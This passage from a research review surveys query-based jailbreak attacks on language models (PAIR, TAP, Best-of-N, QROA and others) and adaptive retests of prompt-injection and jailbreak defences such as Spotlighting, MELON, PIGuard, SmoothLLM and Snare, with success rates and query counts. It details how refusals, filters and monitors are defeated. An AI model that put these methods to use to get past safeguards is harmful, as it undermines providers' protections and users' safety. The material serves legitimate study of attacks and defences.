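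### What other users lose

Many developers use log-probabilities to decide when to trust a model. Suppose the tea shop uses a model to sort customer emails into complaints and orders. If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.98, the shop can file the email automatically, and if it gives 0.55, a person can check. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes using log-probabilities this way. When GPT-5 came out without them, a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* asked what they could use instead. The shop could ask the model the same question several times and count the answers, but that costs more and gives a rougher estimate.

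Rationing token probabilities, as Google did with Gemini 1.5, can hinder legitimate users as well as attackers. An attacker's search needs many more probabilities than a developer trying out the feature, but so does a business that sorts thousands of emails a day. A user who reached Google's limit called the feature "unusable".

Removing logit bias would also interfere with useful research. Carlini and colleagues list work that uses it to keep a model's output within a required format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. They suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still stop their attack.

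Hiding the scores also deprives outsiders of a way to check on providers. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a model's last layer sets a pattern in the scores it can produce, and that this pattern works as a signature. If the scores change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. A new signature suggests more extensive retraining. The signature could also reveal that a company is selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues argued that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers and that companies might do well to leave the scores available.

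Hiding token probabilities also hinders outside safety testing. A researcher who can't see them may miss a jailbreak that a search using them would have found, which could make the model look safer than it is. The provider can avoid this mistake in its own tests because its staff can still see every probability.

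## Searches that see only the model's replies (2023 to 2026)

An attacker who can't get token probabilities can still read the model's replies. In October 2023, months before OpenAI closed the logit-bias loophole, Chao and colleagues published PAIR, a search that uses only those replies. Later attacks of this kind differ mainly in how they use the replies, and some hardly use them.

### What replaces the log-probability

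These attacks have to turn each reply into a number. The method that needs the least computation is a refusal test, a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a reply without them as a success. It can't rank one refusal above another, and it accepts evasive or useless replies.

A judge model, usually a language model instructed to grade, does better. It reads the request and the reply and returns a verdict or a rating. If the tea shop's chatbot writes "Sorry, I only take orders", the judge might give it 1 out of 10. "I can't write poems, but a good Assam is like a warm blanket" might get 4, and a full poem would get 10. The second reply is still a refusal, but the customer can see from its higher rating that the wording that produced it is worth developing.

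An attacker can also estimate the chance of compliance directly by sending the same prompt many times and counting the successes, but this takes many queries. In the earlier example, the token scores immediately showed that an added word raised the probability of "Here" from 0.02 to 0.10. In 30 replies, "Here" would come first about once before the change and about three times after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

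### Rewriting after each reply

After each reply and verdict, PAIR's attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve, then revises its prompt. The attacker is given the whole history of the search, but each prompt goes to the target in a new conversation.

The limit of 90 queries comes from running 30 separate searches of up to three rounds each. Chao and colleagues chose many short searches because most jailbreaks turned up in the first or second round. In very long searches, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from fresh starts, and less of it from learning from replies than the design suggests. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna when the attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and on 69% when it was GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5's safety training interfered.

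Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into a tree search in *Tree of Attacks*. Their method, TAP, repeats four steps up to ten times:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator rates each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
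4. The search keeps the ten prompts with the highest ratings.

The second step saves queries because it happens before any prompt is sent to the target. For example, a model trying to get a poem out of the tea shop's chatbot might drift into asking how to brew tea. The chatbot would answer, but that would bring the model no closer to a poem.

On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell to 72% because off-topic prompts could fill the ten places and push out useful ones. The average rose to 55.4 queries. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers ran that version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1 queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP needed an average of 116 queries to reach 60%. These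 models are now old, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

### Repeated random variation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) dropped the attacker model. Its program randomly changes the letters and capitals of a request, so that "write a poem about tea" might become "wRite a peom abOut tea". It sends the result, has a judge assess the reply, and starts again from the original request if the attempt failed. It uses the replies only to determine when to stop.

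On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N, which varies the request on each try, succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. With 500 tries, its success rate was 3.5 to 22 times that of repeating the request unchanged, depending on which of three models was tested.

The successful prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time when the researchers sent them again, depending on the model. Best-of-N had mostly found lucky combinations of a prompt and a random reply, which is enough for an attacker who needs the answer only once.

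Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate after $N$ tries with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet correspond to $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$, which would put the success rate after 1,000 tries at about 62%. For text attacks, curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law.

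A slow rise like this can occur simply because some requests are harder than others. If half the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%, the overall success rate is 33% after 10 tries, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Nearly all the easy requests succeed within the first 100 tries, so the later rise comes from the hard ones.

Researchers can also work out the rate for a small budget from a larger set of stored tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the exact formula. If $k$ of $M$ stored tries succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one success is

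$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

If 2 of 10 tries succeed, a random selection of 3 of them includes at least one success 53% of the time. This figure applies to a real attacker only if the tries differ. If the prompt never changes and the target always gives the same reply, ten tries are equivalent to one.

### A small predictor of success

Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) returned to suffixes in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*. Their attack, QROA, changes tokens at random, as the score-based searches do, but its score comes from a classifier that rates the harmfulness of the target's reply from 0 to 1.

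Random changes produce far more candidates than an attacker can send, so QROA trains a small neural network to predict the score from the suffix alone. In each round, the network ranks a large batch of variations, and QROA sends only the most promising ones to the target. It stores their scores and trains the network on a random sample of past results. QROA chooses where to search next by estimated score, with a bonus for suffixes whose scores are still uncertain. Without the bonus, it might keep refining an early success and never find a better one.

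At the end, QROA sends each promising suffix 30 more times and keeps those that a statistical test shows to work more than 20% of the time. The reported success rate uses the same threshold, counting a request as a success if its best suffix works at least 20% of the time. By this measure, QROA succeeded on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 5,000 queries and 92% with 30,000. On GPT-4o mini, the rates were 24% and 44%. These budgets are roughly 55 and 330 times PAIR's limit.

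An attacker can reuse a universal suffix across many requests instead of running a new search for each one. Jawad and colleagues optimised one suffix per model on 20 requests and tested it on 50 new ones. The suffix met the 20% threshold on 68% of the new requests for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for GPT-4o mini.

### Why none of these needs a proxy

In all four attacks, the target's own reply determines whether an attempt has worked. PAIR and TAP use helper models, but none of these stand in for the target, and Best-of-N's only helper is its judge.

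QROA is a borderline case. Its predictor, which Jawad and colleagues call a surrogate, filters candidates for the target, as the proxy does in GCQ. But apart from some general word representations borrowed from a model such as GPT-2, the predictor learns everything from the target's replies, so the attacker doesn't need a public model that behaves like the target. A defence that only stopped jailbreaks from transferring between models would therefore leave all four attacks working.

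### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors affect the search as well as the reported result. If the judge misses a jailbreak, the search discards a working prompt and uses more queries. If it counts a failed attempt as a jailbreak, the search stops with a prompt that doesn't work.

Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 replies:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
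|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Refusal test from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |

The PAIR paper used Llama Guard to detect successful jailbreaks because it had few false alarms and anyone could rerun it. Llama Guard missed nearly half the jailbreaks, so PAIR may have been more effective than its published rates suggest.

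For a single verdict per request, *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks spread over long conversations, gives a formula linking the observed rate $\hat{s}$ to the true rate $s$:

$$\hat{s} = (1-\beta)s + \alpha(1-s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags, and $\beta$ is the share of jailbreaks it misses. With the paper's values of 12% and 15%, an observed rate of 70.6% implies a true rate of about 80%. The paper gives 70%, which appears to be an arithmetic mistake.

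Repeated tries make false alarms much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. An attack that never worked would appear to succeed on most requests. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand. This removed the false successes but biased the measured success rate downward, because the search had already stopped on those requests and might have succeeded if it had continued. They think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off.

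Newer judges aren't necessarily better. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful replies, while three general chat models found 6% to 65%. Putting harmless framing around a harmful reply changed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and a single refusal sentence at the start was often enough. A search that uses such a judge could therefore discard a full answer because it opens with a refusal.

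The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues' results. With a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Readable prompts and exact strings

Language models choose tokens that are likely to come next, so the prompts they write are usually hard for a perplexity filter to detect. In Chao and colleagues' test, a filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, however, the filter cut PAIR's rate from 51% to 17%. The researchers added the filter after PAIR had developed its prompts, so PAIR could not adapt to it.

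Only attacks that write ordinary prose have this advantage. QROA makes its suffixes through random token changes, and Best-of-N scrambles words, so a perplexity filter would probably catch many of their prompts.

Attacks that see only replies are also better suited to getting a chatbot to comply with a request than to making it produce an exact string. If the customer wants a poem about tea, any such poem will do, and a judge can tell a near miss from a flat refusal. If the customer needs one particular line, almost every reply is equally wrong, and a judge that grades helpfulness can't tell which is closest. The customer could ask the chatbot to repeat the line, but that fails if the chatbot declines to write it. None of the four papers tests exact strings, so it remains unclear how much harder they are to produce without token scores.

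### Eleven attacks with the same budget

Published success rates often can't be compared, even when they use the same judge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* notes that some papers average over all tries while others count a request as a success if any try works. An attack that works on three tries out of ten for every request scores 30% by the first method and 100% by the second. Papers also allow different numbers of tries.

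In August 2026, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared eleven attacks with the same limit of 100 calls to the target per request. Every reply counted towards the limit, including refusals and any the attack used for practice. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two open models from OpenAI called gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. All attacks that needed an attacker model used the same small one, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Llama Guard 4 judged the replies. This table gives the average success rate over the five targets on 100 requests, for five of the attacks:

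| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and place it inside another task, and Rainbow Teaming builds a varied archive of prompts. TAP beats Best-of-N at small call budgets, ties with it at 30 calls and falls behind after that. PAIR ranks last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Which attack appears stronger can therefore depend on the budget a paper reports.

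One possible reason for Best-of-N's late gains is that random changes keep producing new variations after a rewriting model stops, as PAIR's did in long searches. Judge errors may also contribute, since the study counts a request as a success if Llama Guard 4 flags any reply, and Best-of-N's many replies give it more chances to flag one wrongly. But these errors probably have little effect on the GPT-4o results. He and colleagues report 54.5% success after 100 calls on a second set of requests, and Hughes and colleagues found 50% after checking by hand.

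Eight fixed templates from an older attack, CodeAttack, averaged 90.7% on that second set without any search. Only ReNeLLM did better, so a complicated search is not always worth the effort.

A provider can see and limit calls to the target, but some attacks also make calls to an attacker model. To succeed on 60% of requests to the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and an average of 17.5 to its attacker model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls.

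He and colleagues then tested newer commercial models with a limit of 20 calls, this time using GPT-4o as the judge. They included their own attack, ReCode.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The older attacks had become much less effective, especially Best-of-N and the fixed templates. However, ReCode, which uses only text and no proxy, averaged about seven target calls per request on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an equal number of calls to the small attacker model. All three companies have since released newer models, and the study doesn't report a human check of GPT-4o's verdicts. Even so, the results are strong evidence that these 2025 and early 2026 models could still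 be jailbroken with few calls, even though their token scores were hidden.

### Combining attacks and targeting words

Two other attacks from 2026 try to use fewer queries. LASH (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that different attacks work on different models and requests. It runs three attacks, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, for at most 20 queries in total and keeps their prompts, including those that failed. A language model then blends these prompts into a new one, using weights that set how much to take from each. The search repeatedly changes the weights at random and keeps those that produce the highest-rated prompts.

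LASH succeeded on 74.5% of 100 requests across six models, using an average of 30 queries with a limit of 160. The next best method, TAP, succeeded on 40.7%. Most of the targets were old or small models. LASH succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o mini but only 31% on GPT-5.4 nano, where it averaged 62 queries. If success had been judged only by whether the model refused, LASH's overall rate would have been 84.5%, and PAIR's would have been 52% instead of 27.5%.

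Choosing the weights mattered a great deal on GPT-4o mini, where equal weights gave a success rate of only 24%. But GPT-4o mini was also the judge, both during the search and in the final evaluation. LASH keeps whatever that judge rates highly, including replies it overrates, so the success rate might be lower with an independent judge.

A perplexity filter lowered LASH's average success rate only to 70.8%, while Llama Guard 3, screening both prompts and replies, lowered it to 18%. LASH doesn't take defences into account when it writes prompts. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with the original Llama Guard checking the replies, the success rate fell only from 84% to 80%. TAP could react to the guard's refusals, but the guard was also an older model. The two tests differ too much to show how much reacting helps.

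The other attack is TriageFuzz, from *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Fuzzing means testing software with many altered inputs. Chen and colleagues found that a few words in a request usually account for most of a model's tendency to refuse, and that different models refuse largely the same requests. TriageFuzz therefore uses the internals of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find those words, and has an attacker model rewrite only that part of the prompt.

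On six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 42.5% to 83% of requests within 10 queries and 88% to 96% within 25. On Gemma 7B, it reached a 90% success rate with 18 queries, while the best competing attack needed 62. Within 25 queries, it succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o and 94% to GPT-3.5.

TriageFuzz has access only to the target's replies, but it uses an open model as a proxy to choose which words to change and to rank the failed prompts for the next round. It uses the target's replies only to decide when to stop. In that respect it resembles a transfer attack with many attempts. A defence that made the target's refusals less like those of public models could therefore slow it down, though Chen and colleagues found that switching between three open models changed the success rate by no more than 3 points.

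## Twelve defences retested against attackers who adapt (October 2025)

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences that developers can add to a model's safety training. The group came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and included Chawin Sitawarin, the first author of both PubDef and PAL. Their attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the twelve, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

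They blame the original tests, most of which used a fixed list of old attack texts or ran a general-purpose search such as GCG with little compute. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence.

### What a fixed list of attacks measures

Suppose the tea shop has collected 100 prompts that got its chatbot to write poems. It adds a filter that blocks any message containing "poem", "verse" or "rhyme", sends the 100 prompts again and gets two poems. The shop could report that its filter cuts attack success to 2%, but that figure covers only the old prompts. A customer whose message the filter blocks can instead ask for "four short lines about tea, each ending with the same sound".

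A test like this is in effect a transfer attack. The texts on the list worked on an earlier model, or on the same model without the defence, and the test measures how many still work against the defended model. A defence that only blocks known attacks, or only stops attacks from transferring, can therefore look almost perfect. PubDef likewise did well against transfer attacks but poorly once the attacker could query the classifier.

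A defence that fails against a fixed list of old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones, but one that passes may or may not stop them. Adaptive tests have a milder version of this limit, since an attacker who finds nothing may not have looked hard enough. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

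They describe an attack as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each candidate by its effect on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the search using what it has found, and start again.

GCG and a person who keeps rewording a refused request both fit this description. Nasr and colleagues consider a defence broken if any version of the loop defeats it. They used four versions, and for each defence they picked the ones they thought most likely to work.

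The researchers used standard GCG as their gradient attack. They ran it against only one defence because they consider gradient attacks on text too unreliable to recommend in general.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and revises the text, with five tries per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case and adjusted the model's weights to favour the kind of writing it had produced in the higher-scoring sessions. PAIR's attacker model also revises its prompts, but its weights never change. The attacker model here had no safety training, and its instructions included the method section of the paper describing the defence. Against one defence, it failed almost completely at first, found a few partial successes midway through training, and then improved quickly.

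The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of them and the target's responses, then writes new versions. A separate critic model rates these from 1 to 10. To keep the pool varied, the program sorts attempts by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. Each search sends the target at most 800 queries.

For the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it responded, and shorter attacks earned more points.

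None of the four attacks needed a proxy model, because all of them used feedback from the defended system. The search attack relied mainly on written output, but it also used the confidence scores of any filter it faced. The reinforcement learning attack used token probabilities.

### Results by type of defence

Only two of the twelve tests involved jailbreaks, and the other ten involved prompt injection. Eight of those ten used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as messaging and booking travel while the attacker hides an instruction in the material it reads. The attacks in both jailbreak tests used token probabilities or gradients, so the study is only indirect evidence about jailbreakers who can see just the model's replies.

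The table gives the AgentDojo results for defences that developers can add to any model. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the query counts exclude failed searches.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
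| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

**Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resisted hidden instructions. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%,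 so its weakness there was visible even with the fixed attack. The researchers conclude that prompting adds no robustness. However, Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This may be a real effect, or it may reflect the large differences they saw between runs.

The third prompting defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. Its developers used gradients to optimise text against existing attacks, so that adding it to the prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and GCG 96%.

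**Training against known attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers. The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance had also failed to protect against new ones. Continuing to attack the model during training had worked, but only against the kinds of attack used. R2D2 was trained this way against GCG suffixes and had the same limitation, as Andriushchenko and colleagues defeated it with a new template.

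**Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that look for injected instructions, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. Of the four, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. It might resist less well if a developer made it lenient enough for normal use. The twelve defences didn't include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses on its models.

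**Secrets.** Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and the incoming text, and asks it to repeat the word and ignore the text. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains instructions. The reinforcement learning attack found texts that passed this test but still made the target do a different task, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the incoming text.

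On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it was given details of how MELON worked. Keeping the defence secret lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, far more than Fenaux and colleagues found for image classifiers, but most attacks still succeeded.

### People and programs

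Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each task while the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A developer who tests a defence only with current automated attacks may therefore miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

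In the contest, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% with no defence. But on five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than with no defence. Participants may have learned from the undefended version of the task, or different people may have attempted the two versions.

### Does the attacker's budget matter?

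Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence works against an attacker who knows its design and has plenty of computing power, as security research normally assumes. Good encryption can withstand such an attacker because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. The researchers don't think a defence deserves similar trust if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours. This is their answer to developers who could object that no real attacker has unlimited resources, so a defence that makes attacks require more resources is still worth having.

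The objection doesn't matter much for most of these defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 queries with Spotlighting and 13 with no defence. Even PIGuard raised the median only to 46 queries, which almost any attacker could make.

It matters more for GPT-5 Mini, where 19% to 53% of searches failed within 800 queries, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would achieve a high success rate there too, for example by running several searches in parallel. They did not test this, and most single searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

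Their reply also treats computing power as the main resource. An attacker can rent more GPUs, but every query goes to the provider's servers, and the provider can refuse to answer or close the account. The attackers in the study faced neither restriction. The study also doesn't report the total queries and computing power needed to break a defence. Its query counts omit failed searches and calls to the models that wrote and rated the attacks, and it gives no comparable figures for reinforcement learning.

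### Combined defences

Nasr and colleagues say their attacks kept working when they combined several filters, but they give no figures for this. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, reports more encouraging results. Its strongest recommended combination uses two filters before the model, a safety reminder in the prompt and three filters after it. This combination reduced the success of five attacks on two older models by an average of 97.4%. The filters have 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds per reply. On GPT-5.4 mini, the combination stopped all five attacks but wrongly rejected 7.6% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones.

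However, the researchers chose the five attacks for their success on undefended models. They acknowledge that choosing this way could miss attacks aimed at particular defences.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a smaller combination of defences against an attacker that made ten attempts per request. Their defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the same model check its reply in a new context without the attacker's message. The attacker was a 7B model that worked like PAIR and had no information about the defence except what it could learn from the replies. They also ran a fixed test, which sent each of 300 HarmBench requests once.

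| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen 2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the layered defence in every column, although on Llama its advantage over the reminder alone was small enough to be chance. The fixed test showed no meaningful difference between the reminder and Spotlighting on Llama, but the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting about twice as often as the reminder.

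Checking the reply helped more than adding a second instruction to the prompt. On Qwen, 18.3% of fixed attacks succeeded against the two prompt changes together, only slightly fewer than against Spotlighting alone. Adding the check reduced this to 9.7%. The whole defence raised wrongful refusals on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The prompt changes caused most of those refusals, so a developer might do better to use the check alone.

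An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, so the defence was not applied to them, and they accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then applied the defence to every prompt.

They also measured how much of the attacker's gain came from reading replies. In a test on 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, fixed prompts succeeded on 11. An attacker that was told only that its earlier attempts had failed succeeded on 41. One that saw the replies succeeded on 48, but the difference between these two attackers could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again, which fits PAIR's reliance on fresh starts and Best-of-N's success with random changes. A stronger attacker model might learn more from the replies, since this one saw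 only its last six attempts and the first 500 characters of each reply.

This experiment also shows that replayed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When the researchers took prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen and sent each one once to Llama behind the same defence, 7% worked. An attacker who wrote new prompts for Llama succeeded on 12% to 31% of requests, depending on the defence. The attack took about four minutes per request on a consumer graphics card, so developers can easily run this kind of test.

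### Old, new and refined web pages

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues separated the effect of using a new attack from the effect of adapting it. They tested attacks on AI agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker puts a harmless-looking pop-up on a page, with a button that leads somewhere the attacker controls. The benchmark covers 21 combinations of defence and agent type.

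An older benchmark's pop-ups openly stated the malicious instruction, and several defences had stopped nearly all of them. The new pop-ups hid the instruction, and most of the defences failed even when the attacker did not adapt to them. Averaged over the defences, the unadapted pages succeeded about 81% of the time against agents that read both the page's code and a screenshot, and 78% against agents that see only the screenshot.

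In the adaptive test, a language model rewrote each page using a description of the defence and up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. Both averages rose to 92%, mostly because more attacks succeeded against the few defences that had resisted the fixed pages. SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an injection, had been by far the best defence against the fixed pages. On the first type of agent, it allowed 15.9% of the fixed attacks and 80.6% of the rewritten ones. On the second type, the rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3%.

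Refined pages that had worked on the original agent also succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on two other models behind the same defences, so Bayoumi and colleagues' 7% isn't typical of all attacks. A normal-looking pop-up may transfer more easily because it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one of the detectors on their attack pages. It blocked all of the fixed attacks, but its false alarm rate on similar pop-ups with harmless content rose from 1% to between 39% and 77%. Apparently it had mostly learned to flag pop-ups regardless of their content.

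### Random and learned changes to the prompt

Some defences alter the user's message before the model sees it, to try to break carefully constructed attacks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a message, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. If the model refuses most of the copies, the user gets a refusal.

Random changes should also interfere with a search. If the tea shop's customer changes one word and gets a better reply, the improvement may come from the new word or from a lucky set of random edits. The customer would have to send each version several times to find out. The deliberate noise in the PubDef experiments worked in a similar way and slowed the search considerably. But random changes don't remove the weakness, and an attacker can look for wording that still works after most of them.

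SmoothLLM weakens some existing attacks much more than others. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that it reduced the average success rate of five attacks on three open models from 53% to 23%, while adding 39 seconds per request. It almost completely stopped GCG on Vicuna, but Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search still succeeded on 80% of requests to Qwen, compared with 94% without the defence. None of these attacks was adapted to SmoothLLM. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers mostly succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

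AlcaTRAz, from September 2026, replaces random changes with a learned rule that inserts punctuation at set points in the message. For example, "write a poem about tea" might become "write a (poem) about; tea". A program found the rule by starting with random ones, testing them on 230 attack prompts, and repeatedly combining and altering the best.

The researchers tested the result on 33 open models with 22 types of attack. A judge model rated replies from 0 to 10 for how fully they met the harmful request, and the share scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Answers to ordinary short questions got only slightly worse. RA-LLM, an older defence that deletes random parts of the prompt, led to many more refusals than using no defence, but did not reduce the share of replies scoring 8 or more.

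Reš and colleagues tested AlcaTRAz only against fixed attacks, which represent attackers who don't know about the defence. They distinguish these attackers from those who know that a defence exists and those who know the exact rule and can optimise against it, and they explicitly claim no robustness against the last kind. A query-based attacker might not need to know the rule, though. AlcaTRAz always changes a given message in the same way, so a search that sends its candidates through the defended system would automatically favour texts that work after the change. AlcaTRAz might be easier to search against than SmoothLLM because it adds no randomness to the feedback.

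### Traps in the search signal

Snare, which first appeared in February 2026, tries to mislead the search itself. Its developers choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model so that adding a trap to a suffix seems to bring the attack closer to success. For a suffix $S$ and a copy $S'$ with one token replaced by a trap, part of the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; L(S') - L(S) + \gamma\big)$$

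where $L$ is the attacker's loss and $\gamma$ is a margin. This term is zero only when the trap lowers the attacker's loss by at least $\gamma$. Another term penalises the model if $L(S')$ falls below a set floor, so the trap looks promising but shouldn't lead to a full jailbreak.

Suppose the tea shop's customer has a suffix with a loss of 4.7, the margin is 0.5 and the floor is 3. Training pushes the trapped version's loss below 4.2 but keeps it above 3. The customer sees an improvement, keeps the trap token and gets stuck. Two further terms make the gradient favour traps and encourage harmless replies that aren't refusals, so an attacker who only checks for refusals stops too early.

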